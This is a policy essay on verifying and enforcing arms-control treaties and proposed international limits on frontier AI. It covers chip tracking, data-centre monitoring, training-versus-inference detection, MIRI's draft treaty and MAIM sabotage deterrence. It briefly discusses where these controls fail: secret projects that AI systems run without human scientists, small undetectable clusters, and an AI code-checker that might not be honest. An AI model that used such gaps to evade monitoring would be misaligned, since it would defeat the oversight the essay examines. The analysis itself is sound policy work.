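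Coe and Vaynman find this pattern between the world wars. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors, because battleships took years to build and stood in open yards where spies and journalists could see them. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but the British Admiralty was confident they would notice a large one. Armies and air forces were harder to limit, because a state could quickly call up conscripts or convert aircraft factories. Inspections could have dealt with this, but Britain refused them. Its military stocks were dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty feared that visits would expose the "bareness of the cupboard". France would then have had reason to doubt that Britain could defend it.

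The same problem arose in the INF talks in the early 1980s, when the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories either. The final treaty limited access and relied partly on a sensor at the factory gate that could distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones without revealing the permitted missiles' design.

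In Iraq, Saddam Hussein kept obstructing inspectors even though he had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. He hoped to restart them later. Most of the disputes concerned his palaces and the office that ran his personal security. That office had also hidden the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams, so he had good reason to fear for his life. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of guilt.

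Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off, which seems too strong. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and let them into the palaces. The inspectors made over 700 visits and found no nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, but the United States still invaded.

The three arms races they study, over Iraq, between the world wars and in the Cold War, account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. It is unclear how much of that spending was due to the trade-off, because some of these governments wanted superiority and might have refused limits however safe the inspections were.

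Recent events have probably made the problem worse. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear plants that IAEA inspectors had been visiting. Iranian officials accused the agency of helping the attackers, which it denied, and Iran suspended cooperation with it. The attackers had many other sources of intelligence, so outsiders can't tell whether the inspections helped them. Even so, a government that fears an attack now has another reason to keep inspectors out.

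A neutral inspectorate could help by reporting only whether a state is complying, but both sides would have to trust that nobody had infiltrated it. Better satellites avoid this problem by reducing the need for visits.

### When weapons look like civilian products

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They graded 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and businesses use them. Inspectors have to get closer when the two uses look alike, and a closer look exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology is widely used.

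| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: treaties that rely on spying or restrict inspectors |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology: almost no treaties |

Nuclear inspectors must enter plants that could supply either power stations or bombs. States could accept this because such plants are fairly isolated from the rest of their armed forces and industry. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but they did not mention any risk to other military secrets.

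Anti-satellite weapons fall in the bottom right-hand corner of the table, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on these weapons between 1978 and 1989, and all of them failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to settle such doubts could create "an unacceptable risk" to American secrets.

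The dead zone contains only five technologies, including the motor vehicle, which hardly anyone has wanted to ban. The lack of treaties there is therefore only modest evidence that difficulties with inspection prevented them. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, and suggest that states may do better to agree on how they use such technologies than on who may have them.

The two studies also disagree about why the superpowers failed to freeze their missile numbers in 1964 but agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe stress a change in the missiles, which by the late 1960s were going into underground silos while civilian rockets still used open launch pads. Both changes probably mattered, since even good satellites are little help if military and civilian rockets look the same.

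### The Biological Weapons Convention

States were able to ban biological weapons in 1972, even though biotechnology is in the dead zone, because they left verification out of the treaty. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto.

According to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), one of Richard Guthrie's daily reports on the talks, the ban covers everything relevant to biological weapons unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. This keeps the ban up to date, because it applies even to germs that nobody has discovered yet. But it means that an inspector would have to judge what a laboratory's work is for.

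The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, then used it to hide its own weapons programme. Within two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that became part of the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the real cause but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

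The main breakthrough came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. British and American experts visited four of its sites in January 1991. They found no weapons, but they saw chambers for testing germs in the air and left convinced that the programme was offensive. President Boris Yeltsin admitted this in 1992. Researchers later mapped where the Sverdlovsk victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

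In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected it in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials said it would endanger biodefence work and companies' secrets without catching a determined cheat, which is close to the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. Six weeks later the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory and a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to study the threat. Washington considered this work defensive and legal, but would probably have been alarmed to find Russia doing the same.

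Members are trying again through a working group they set up in 2022. By February 2026 they had agreed that the convention's next review conference, in 2027, should create another group to discuss compliance and verification. They had not agreed on how much of the convention it should cover. The United States wanted it to concentrate on the articles that ban the weapons and require states to destroy them. Many other states wanted it to cover more, and some of those states wanted to include the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes.

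According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), members had provisionally agreed on about 90 per cent of the draft report by 18 August. But any member can block the whole text, and Iran and Russia had both raised objections at recent sessions. The United States had also questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. Later that week, the diplomat in charge of those passages was still trying to settle whether any future arrangements could be binding (CBW Events, 2026).

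The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) pointed out in September that this left five days of negotiation. The talks began on 7 December with a video message from António Guterres, who warned that AI and biotechnology are making it easier to develop biological weapons, and that the convention still has no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). More than half a century after banning the weapons, members will still have to negotiate any system of inspections, even if the working group finishes its report.

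## How could limits on AI development be verified?

AI, like biology, is hard to inspect because permitted and prohibited work can look alike. But training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a great deal of electricity and which only a few companies can make. Most proposals for verifying limits on AI therefore start with the chips. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected state, those that need its consent, and those that need rules about the chips themselves.

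| | What others can measure | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Factory output, sales and location | Who owns some of the chips already sold |
| Data centres | Buildings and cooling equipment, by satellite | Where the smaller ones are |
| Power use | Large, steady demand in utility records | Whether the customer is a data centre or a factory |
| Training runs | Code, data and the number of calculations | How capable the finished model will be |
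| Staff | The few people with the right skills | What they are working on |
| Research | Code, experiment records and publications | Ideas that nobody has written down |

### Chips compared with enriched uranium

Nuclear safeguards work as well as they do because every bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only specialised plants can make. Advanced chips are a fairly similar bottleneck for AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory used with them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that, with so few producers, it is feasible to track every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at the few factories that make the chips.

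The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Epoch AI, a research group, counted 20.2 million of them worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't establish where they are. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house them for only 15 per cent of the total, although it looked just for large sites.

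Big data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s (a common Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power). It missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for unknown facilities to fail before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of known ones. They note that their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single study of public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

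The comparison with uranium fails in other ways too. Weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses, but the same chip can train a new model and, hours later, run an existing one for customers (called inference). The amount of uranium a bomb needs changes little from year to year, while the computing needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling. An inspector who knows where every chip is still has to find out what each one is being used for and whether the agreed limit is still low enough.

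### What could be checked, and how soon?

The 2025 Oxford study by Harack and colleagues examines five families of agreements, and the last includes rules for both data centres and weapons.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge, for example of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can accept the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share resources, such as chips | Yes, on the same condition | The same |
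| Pool resources for a joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Harack and colleagues make four assumptions to keep these judgements from being too hopeful. They assume that companies can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms will quickly get more out of each chip, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work. A plan that works under all four should also work in easier conditions.

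The study's main finding is that many AI agreements can be verified without speculative technology, and that rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years. It also finds that detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles as well as technical ones. It argues that governments can make later agreements cheaper and safer by starting work now on verification equipment and policy. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) had reached a similar view from the history of nuclear treaties. It recommends building an incomplete system early, so that governments can complete it quickly if they ever want to.

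Data centres are hard to check because a state must show that its computations followed the rules without showing the computations themselves. Harack and colleagues propose to do this in stages:

1. Equipment in the data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that is tied to a particular set of data but doesn't reveal it.
2. The owner gives the string to the other state and keeps the data.
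3. Later, the owner loads the data, including the code and the model, into a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the string and test whether the work broke any rule. The other state receives only the result.

Some leading chips already have security features that could produce the strings. The alternative is to put recording devices on the network and inspect the hardware to make sure all traffic passes through them. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install such devices in as little as several months, because the devices can use older types of chip that both sides know how to make or test. New features inside AI chips would take several years to spread, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without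 Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is a recent study of recording everything that enters and leaves a group of chips.

The estimate of several months covers only the devices, not a working system. According to the study, many questions remain about the cost and time of using them on a large scale, and a plan for the neutral data centre is among the research still to be done. Five years of serious effort is a better estimate for the whole task, and it isn't clear that this effort has begun.

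### Telling training from inference

A simpler aim is to confirm that a chip is only doing inference. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this with an external coil that measures the current flowing to a chip. Kimpson recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip was idling, doing inference or training, then gave a program examples of only the permitted work. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of prohibited training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training mixed with inference, typically within three seconds.

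The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate, 10,000 chips with a monitor each would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine the readings or follow up only the alarms that persisted. The method also depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work at the start, so inspectors would want to supervise the recording.

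Cryptographic proofs could give more certainty about which model a chip is running. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a company commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. These proofs cover only the responses they accompany, so an inspector would still need to account for the rest of the chip's time.

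If tools like these worked at scale, governments could pause all training and still let people use existing models. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) reports growing interest in starting with this approach, but warns against relying on it alone. Checking that a training run stays within a limit is probably harder, but it would let some training continue. Neither kind of tool is ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a post by a self-described non-expert, points out that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Better tools would let the data centres reopen, so governments would give up less by signing a treaty.

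### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley has drafted a treaty that relies on this kind of hardware control. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI) until it is safe to continue, which might take decades. They think ASI could cause human extinction and that no one yet knows how to make it safe.

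The United States and China would lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only those two countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Other states would therefore have to join. The two countries would form an executive council that decides unanimously, and a technical body would handle day-to-day inspections.

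The limits on training are in floating-point operations (FLOP), single calculations such as multiplying two numbers:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP in total | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by that year. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones on that scale. One of the other drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and two would ban it above 10²⁷, a thousand times MIRI's limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

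Under the scheme described in MIRI's *Summary*, a developer planning a training run in the middle band would report its code, its data and the expected number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run. The technical body could examine the model during training and pause the run if it was alarmed.

Anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored facility. If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit on chips therefore gives much more assurance about compliance with the ban than with the lower threshold.

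At the same speed, a facility with 10,000 H100s, roughly the smallest that satellites can reliably spot, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, so satellites alone could not verify the ban. The draft also relies on mandatory reports, power records, whistleblowers, spying and short-notice inspections. At monitored sites, inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the chips. If they still couldn't confirm what the chips were doing, the site would have to shut down.

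MIRI expects governments to approach such a treaty gradually. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips. In the second stage, they would set up secure channels between officials, share some information about their most capable systems, and give notice of major training runs. After that, they would test verification methods together and negotiate binding limits. The incident channel the two countries announced in September 2026 covers a small part of the second stage.

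### Checking research

Limits on chips would not last if researchers kept finding ways to do more with fewer of them. The draft would therefore also restrict research on much more capable general-purpose models, on training with far less computing power, on training spread across many sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Narrower work, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would stay legal.

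*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) explains that research is harder to check than hardware because an experiment can be small. About half the new algorithms used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that took fewer than eight H100 chips, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The draft also doesn't require clusters that small to be in monitored facilities.

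Two facts make verification a little easier. First, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a larger number of chips, which is easier to detect. Second, Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field. Inspectors could interview many of them.

Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms, five of which are preventive measures rather than verification in the usual sense:

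| Aimed at | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants |
| Companies and researchers known to be able to break the rules | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans |
| Known chips | 5 | Checks for new methods in training code, monitoring of what people ask AI models to do |
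| The spread of knowledge | 3 | Protection of algorithms and of models that can do AI research |

Whistleblowers and spying look like the best ways to detect secret projects. The United States already pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would offer similar rewards. For known companies, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report to inspectors only whether the code breaks the rules, which would protect commercial secrets. But the inspectors would need to know that the check was run every time and that the AI was competent and honest. Other mechanisms are much weaker. Scher includes lie detectors, but notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable and would use their results only as a reason to investigate further.

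The growing role of AI in research makes the prospects for verification less certain. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project needs chips and a copy of a capable model, but no scientists who might reveal it. On the other hand, constant surveillance of an AI system would draw far fewer objections than constant surveillance of a scientist. Scher considers undisclosed data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easily states could verify restrictions on research. This uncertainty is a serious concern for the whole agreement because so much depends on finding small facilities.

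### What could the United States and China check first?

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), by twelve Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to turn general goals into specific claims that someone can check. For example, an inspector could check that "this data centre trained no new models in June", but "humans must keep control of AI" is too vague. The researchers describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Resident auditors would presumably belong to the first, Anthropic's cryptographic proofs to the second and recording devices in data centres to the third. The researchers caution that some methods are much more mature than others, and that officials and companies will have to help find arrangements both countries can accept.

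The location of chips is a good candidate for the first thing to verify, because each side could check it with existing tools while giving away little. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine methods that the United States could introduce within about a year to check where exported chips are, who has them and how they are being used. They think the same methods could help to monitor an international agreement. China may dislike the methods' association with export controls, though, since those controls are meant to restrict its access to chips.

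Countries could also declare large training runs in advance. An article in War on the Rocks considers a deal in which two countries would do this and ban any undeclared or unmonitored runs. It suggests that both might want such a deal if each expects the other to keep developing AI, neither thinks a short lead would bring a lasting monopoly, and a surprise would force a costly emergency response. If either country believes a short lead would be decisive, it has a strong reason to hide its progress, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

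MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a less ambitious approach in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want the talks to remain an exchange of technical advice on matters such as cybersecurity, without negotiating anything like arms control. Such talks would be easier to start, but neither government would learn from them whether the other was limiting its AI development. The two approaches are partly compatible, because technical experts could test verification equipment together before anyone agreed to use it. There is some demand for this work. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

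### Would better algorithms make the limits useless?

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations (FLOP) needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, and 16 H100 chips could train it in nine days instead of two years. Progress can also come suddenly, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of seven on its own.

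Scher and colleagues reply that they would restrict research for this reason, and the technical body could also lower the thresholds as methods improved. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, four years of improvement would take forty even at the higher figure. But Scher calls the guess speculative, and AI systems might replace some of the lost effort. Monitoring chips might therefore be enough for a pause of a few years, while a halt of several decades would depend mostly on the research restrictions, which are much harder to verify.

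Scher and colleagues argue that governments must halt AI development before anyone trains a dangerous system, because verification would be harder afterwards. Inspectors would have to control inference as well as training, and more chips would have spread by then.

### Would inspection expose too much?

Inspections of data centres involve the usual trade-off between transparency and security. To ease this trade-off, Harack and colleagues designed their neutral data centre to release only a verdict. They also suggest checking sensitive work after a delay and keeping AI facilities away from military sites. The MIRI draft is more intrusive, since inspectors would have access to the chips and read the training data in person, though only inside a secure building.

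The reply works best for commercial data centres. Harack and colleagues admit that no scheme would protect secrets perfectly and that theirs needs more research on resisting the most sophisticated hackers. The neutral data centre would be an extremely attractive target because it would hold both countries' secrets at different times. An intelligence agency might reasonably refuse to send its data there even if the mathematics were sound.

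### Who would control the system?

A global system for tracking chips and researchers would give its operators great power. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse it, but argue that the present course is worse. Without an agreement, they say, perhaps one to ten people could end up in control of ASI. They add that states already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some nuclear research, and that shared control, narrow powers and openness could limit abuse. Scher's later paper warns that several of the 28 mechanisms could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate science.

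The comparison with a few people controlling ASI will persuade only readers who think that ASI may arrive soon and that its makers could control it. It also barely covers the danger from the two governments that would run the council. Under the draft, Washington and Beijing could each veto any change, while other countries would have to accept limits they had no vote on. Pakistan's worry about being denied technology would apply much more strongly to this arrangement. The council could admit more members, but each new veto would make it harder to change a threshold when the technology changed.

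## What happens when a state breaks or leaves an agreement?

Inspectors can report that a state has broken a treaty, but other governments have to decide how to respond. Some violators stop when a rival complains or cuts off trade. For the rest, the only threat left may be war, which many of these treaties exist to prevent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, says of limits on AI that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged".

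A threat of punishment can deter cheating without being certain, but better inspection can't make up for governments that are unlikely to respond. Suppose a state would gain 10 by cheating if it went unpunished and lose 20 if other states punished it. It gains on average by cheating as long as the chance of punishment is below one in three. If inspectors are sure to catch it but it sees only a 30 per cent chance that anyone will act, it will cheat. If inspectors would catch it only half the time but others would then act 80 per cent of the time, the chance of punishment is 40 per cent and it will comply.

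### From a private complaint to an attack

A government can always complain privately, since doing so has almost no downside. Private complaints suit small or accidental breaches, which the other state can correct without admitting anything in public. They do much less against deliberate cheating. In 2013 American diplomats privately raised concerns about a Russian missile that they thought broke the INF Treaty, and in 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation. Russia denied it and later deployed the missile.

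Sanctions also hurt the states that impose them, so the threat is most credible against a country with a small economy and few allies. The UN Security Council can oblige every UN member to impose sanctions, but its five permanent members can veto any against themselves or their allies.

Governments can also respond by doing what the violator did. The threat to do so is credible because a state has little reason to keep a limit that its rival ignores. The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019 and tested a missile with a range the treaty had banned the same month. But copying the violator helps only if the banned activity benefits the state that copies it. If one country made mirror bacteria, nobody would be safer if a second country made them too, and the same is true of AI that its makers can't control.

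A threat to attack a state's programme is credible when the attacker can find and destroy the programme and the state has little ability to retaliate. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 under those conditions, though Iraq then moved its weapons work into secret plants. Hardly anyone would believe a threat to bomb Russia, China or the United States for breaking or leaving a treaty. Even nuclear states seldom get their way by threatening force.

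### North Korea leaves

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 but suspended it a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 the United States considered bombing the country's main nuclear complex, but Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery, and a war might have killed hundreds of thousands of people. That October the United States and North Korea made a deal instead, and North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors less suited to making bombs.

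The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, and argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had served the rest in 1993. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that North Korea blamed American hostility and an IAEA resolution. Many members still do not recognise the withdrawal, and no other state has left. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, and repeated UN sanctions have not made it disarm.

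Diplomacy stopped North Korea's plutonium production for eight years under the 1994 Agreed Framework. But the country could still use the exit clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to leave with everything it had built as a member. A stricter clause could require a departing state to dismantle its nuclear plants first, though someone would still have to enforce that requirement.

### Iran stays and is attacked

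Iran has never left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2015 it agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its enrichment of uranium in return for relief from sanctions. The limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The deal also prevented permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to block the return of UN sanctions. If one of the other parties complained of a serious breach, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

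The deal had no comparable penalty for the United States. Donald Trump abandoned it in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran waited a year and then exceeded the limits step by step. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Britain, France and Germany used the deal's special procedure to restore UN sanctions that September.

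The bombing destroyed a lot of equipment, but it also left other governments knowing much less about Iran's nuclear programme. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that inspectors were due to visit an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had only just told them about, on the day the strikes began. They had to cancel, and since then they have been unable to verify what happened to the highly enriched uranium.

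A second war began in late February 2026 with massive American and Israeli strikes. In June the two sides signed a preliminary deal. Its draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them (Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026)). IAEA head Rafael Grossi said Iran's promise not to build a bomb would need "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026)). He expected inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, but Iran said it would allow this only after a final deal (Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026)).

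IAEA inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites in November. Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening more attacks. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran may be hiding work on a bomb, or it may fear more air strikes. The American withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018 makes a new agreement harder to reach, because Iran knows that one president's promise does not bind the next.

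Other governments may notice that Iran stayed in the treaty without a bomb and suffered two wars, while North Korea left, built bombs and suffered none. The comparison is a little misleading, since North Korea could devastate Seoul long before it had a nuclear weapon, but it still makes membership look less attractive.

### The treaty conference of 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members hold a review conference roughly every five years. The latest opened in New York in April 2026, two months after the second war began, and 130 states attended. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes how it failed. The United States insisted on keeping a statement in the final draft that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had dropped a passage condemning the attacks on its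 nuclear plants. On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, gave up without putting the text forward.

It was the third such failure in a row. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes all three to regional disputes and argues that these conferences should not focus on them. That would make agreement easier, but Viet said there were difficulties with other parts of the text too. It would also be odd for the members to review the treaty while avoiding the main dispute over whether one of them was complying with it.

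The treaty remains in force even though the conference did not agree on a text, and nearly all its members still say they support it. But they are less able to respond together to alleged violations. Iran and the United States each accused the other of breaking the rules, and the conference could not endorse either complaint.

### New START runs out

New START had a ten-year term, which the United States and Russia could extend by up to five years. They extended it in February 2021, two days before it would have expired. Russia refused to let inspections resume after the pandemic, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. The treaty allowed a party to withdraw with three months' notice but had no provision for suspension. Russia said it would still keep to the limits on warheads and missiles.

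The United States responded to Russia's breach of New START by withholding its own data and notifications. It offered to resume sharing them if Russia did the same, but Russia did not. The American response was credible and fairly easy to carry out, but it left both sides knowing less about each other's nuclear forces. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did too. The treaty ended in February 2026 without a replacement.

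New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired on a date set by its 2010 terms and a 2021 extension, although the danger from the two arsenals had not passed. A fixed term makes it easier for governments to sign because they know their obligations will end. It also means that they may have to negotiate an extension when they trust each other least.

### Enforcing limits on AI

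The draft agreement on artificial superintelligence (ASI) by Scher and colleagues has an enforcement procedure based largely on the Chemical Weapons Convention:

1. A state that suspects a breach notifies the other state, which has to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If that doesn't settle the matter, the first state can take it to the executive council and ask for a challenge inspection. Once the council agrees, inspectors must get access within 24 hours.
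3. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI chips, or call for sanctions.
4. It can also recommend "protective actions". Scher and colleagues expect that states could ultimately disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

Because the council has to agree unanimously, the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. But Henry Wallace observed of the veto in 1946 that a great power can respond to another's cheating without anyone's permission. The draft helps by letting both countries run their own verification efforts and see all the information the technical body collects, but it offers smaller members no such protection.

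The timetable may be too slow to stop breakout, in which a state moves from compliance to a prohibited capability before others can respond. In the five days allowed for an explanation, a facility with 10,000 H100 chips could do over four times the computing that the draft permits for a single training run. One such run would not necessarily produce anything dangerous, since models above the limit already exist. Scher and colleagues admit that the deadline may need to be shorter. They also consider dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but they prefer to keep the chips so that people can keep using existing AI.

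Finke mentions a more automatic form of enforcement, in which members jointly hold digital keys to each other's AI data centres and any member can halt development by withholding its key. This would avoid the need for an attack, but each government would have to trust that its rivals could not shut down its data centres for other reasons. Finke assumes that no such system exists, so a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

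### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that states will threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects with or without a treaty. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that built artificial superintelligence first might dominate everyone else, or lose control of the system and endanger them. Rivals would therefore disable a project that seemed close to succeeding, and a government that expected this would not start one.

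The proposed ladder of attacks begins with spying, followed by covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. The third step is open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and the fourth is missile strikes on data centres. The last is a wider conflict in which states threaten targets unrelated to AI. Data centres would be hard to protect, since one above ground can't stop hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars.

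The paper recommends that governments keep this balance stable. States would tell each other what they would attack and how, put big data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. They would also use the threat of attack to demand inspections, so that nobody attacked a data centre that only served ordinary customers.

Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and no single step obviously justifies a response. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers, is a usable red line. They add that vague red lines can still deter. American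 generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying exactly what would trigger it, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. That example is weak evidence, because rivals have many other reasons to leave the grid alone. It is also hard for outsiders to tell when AI development no longer depends on human researchers.

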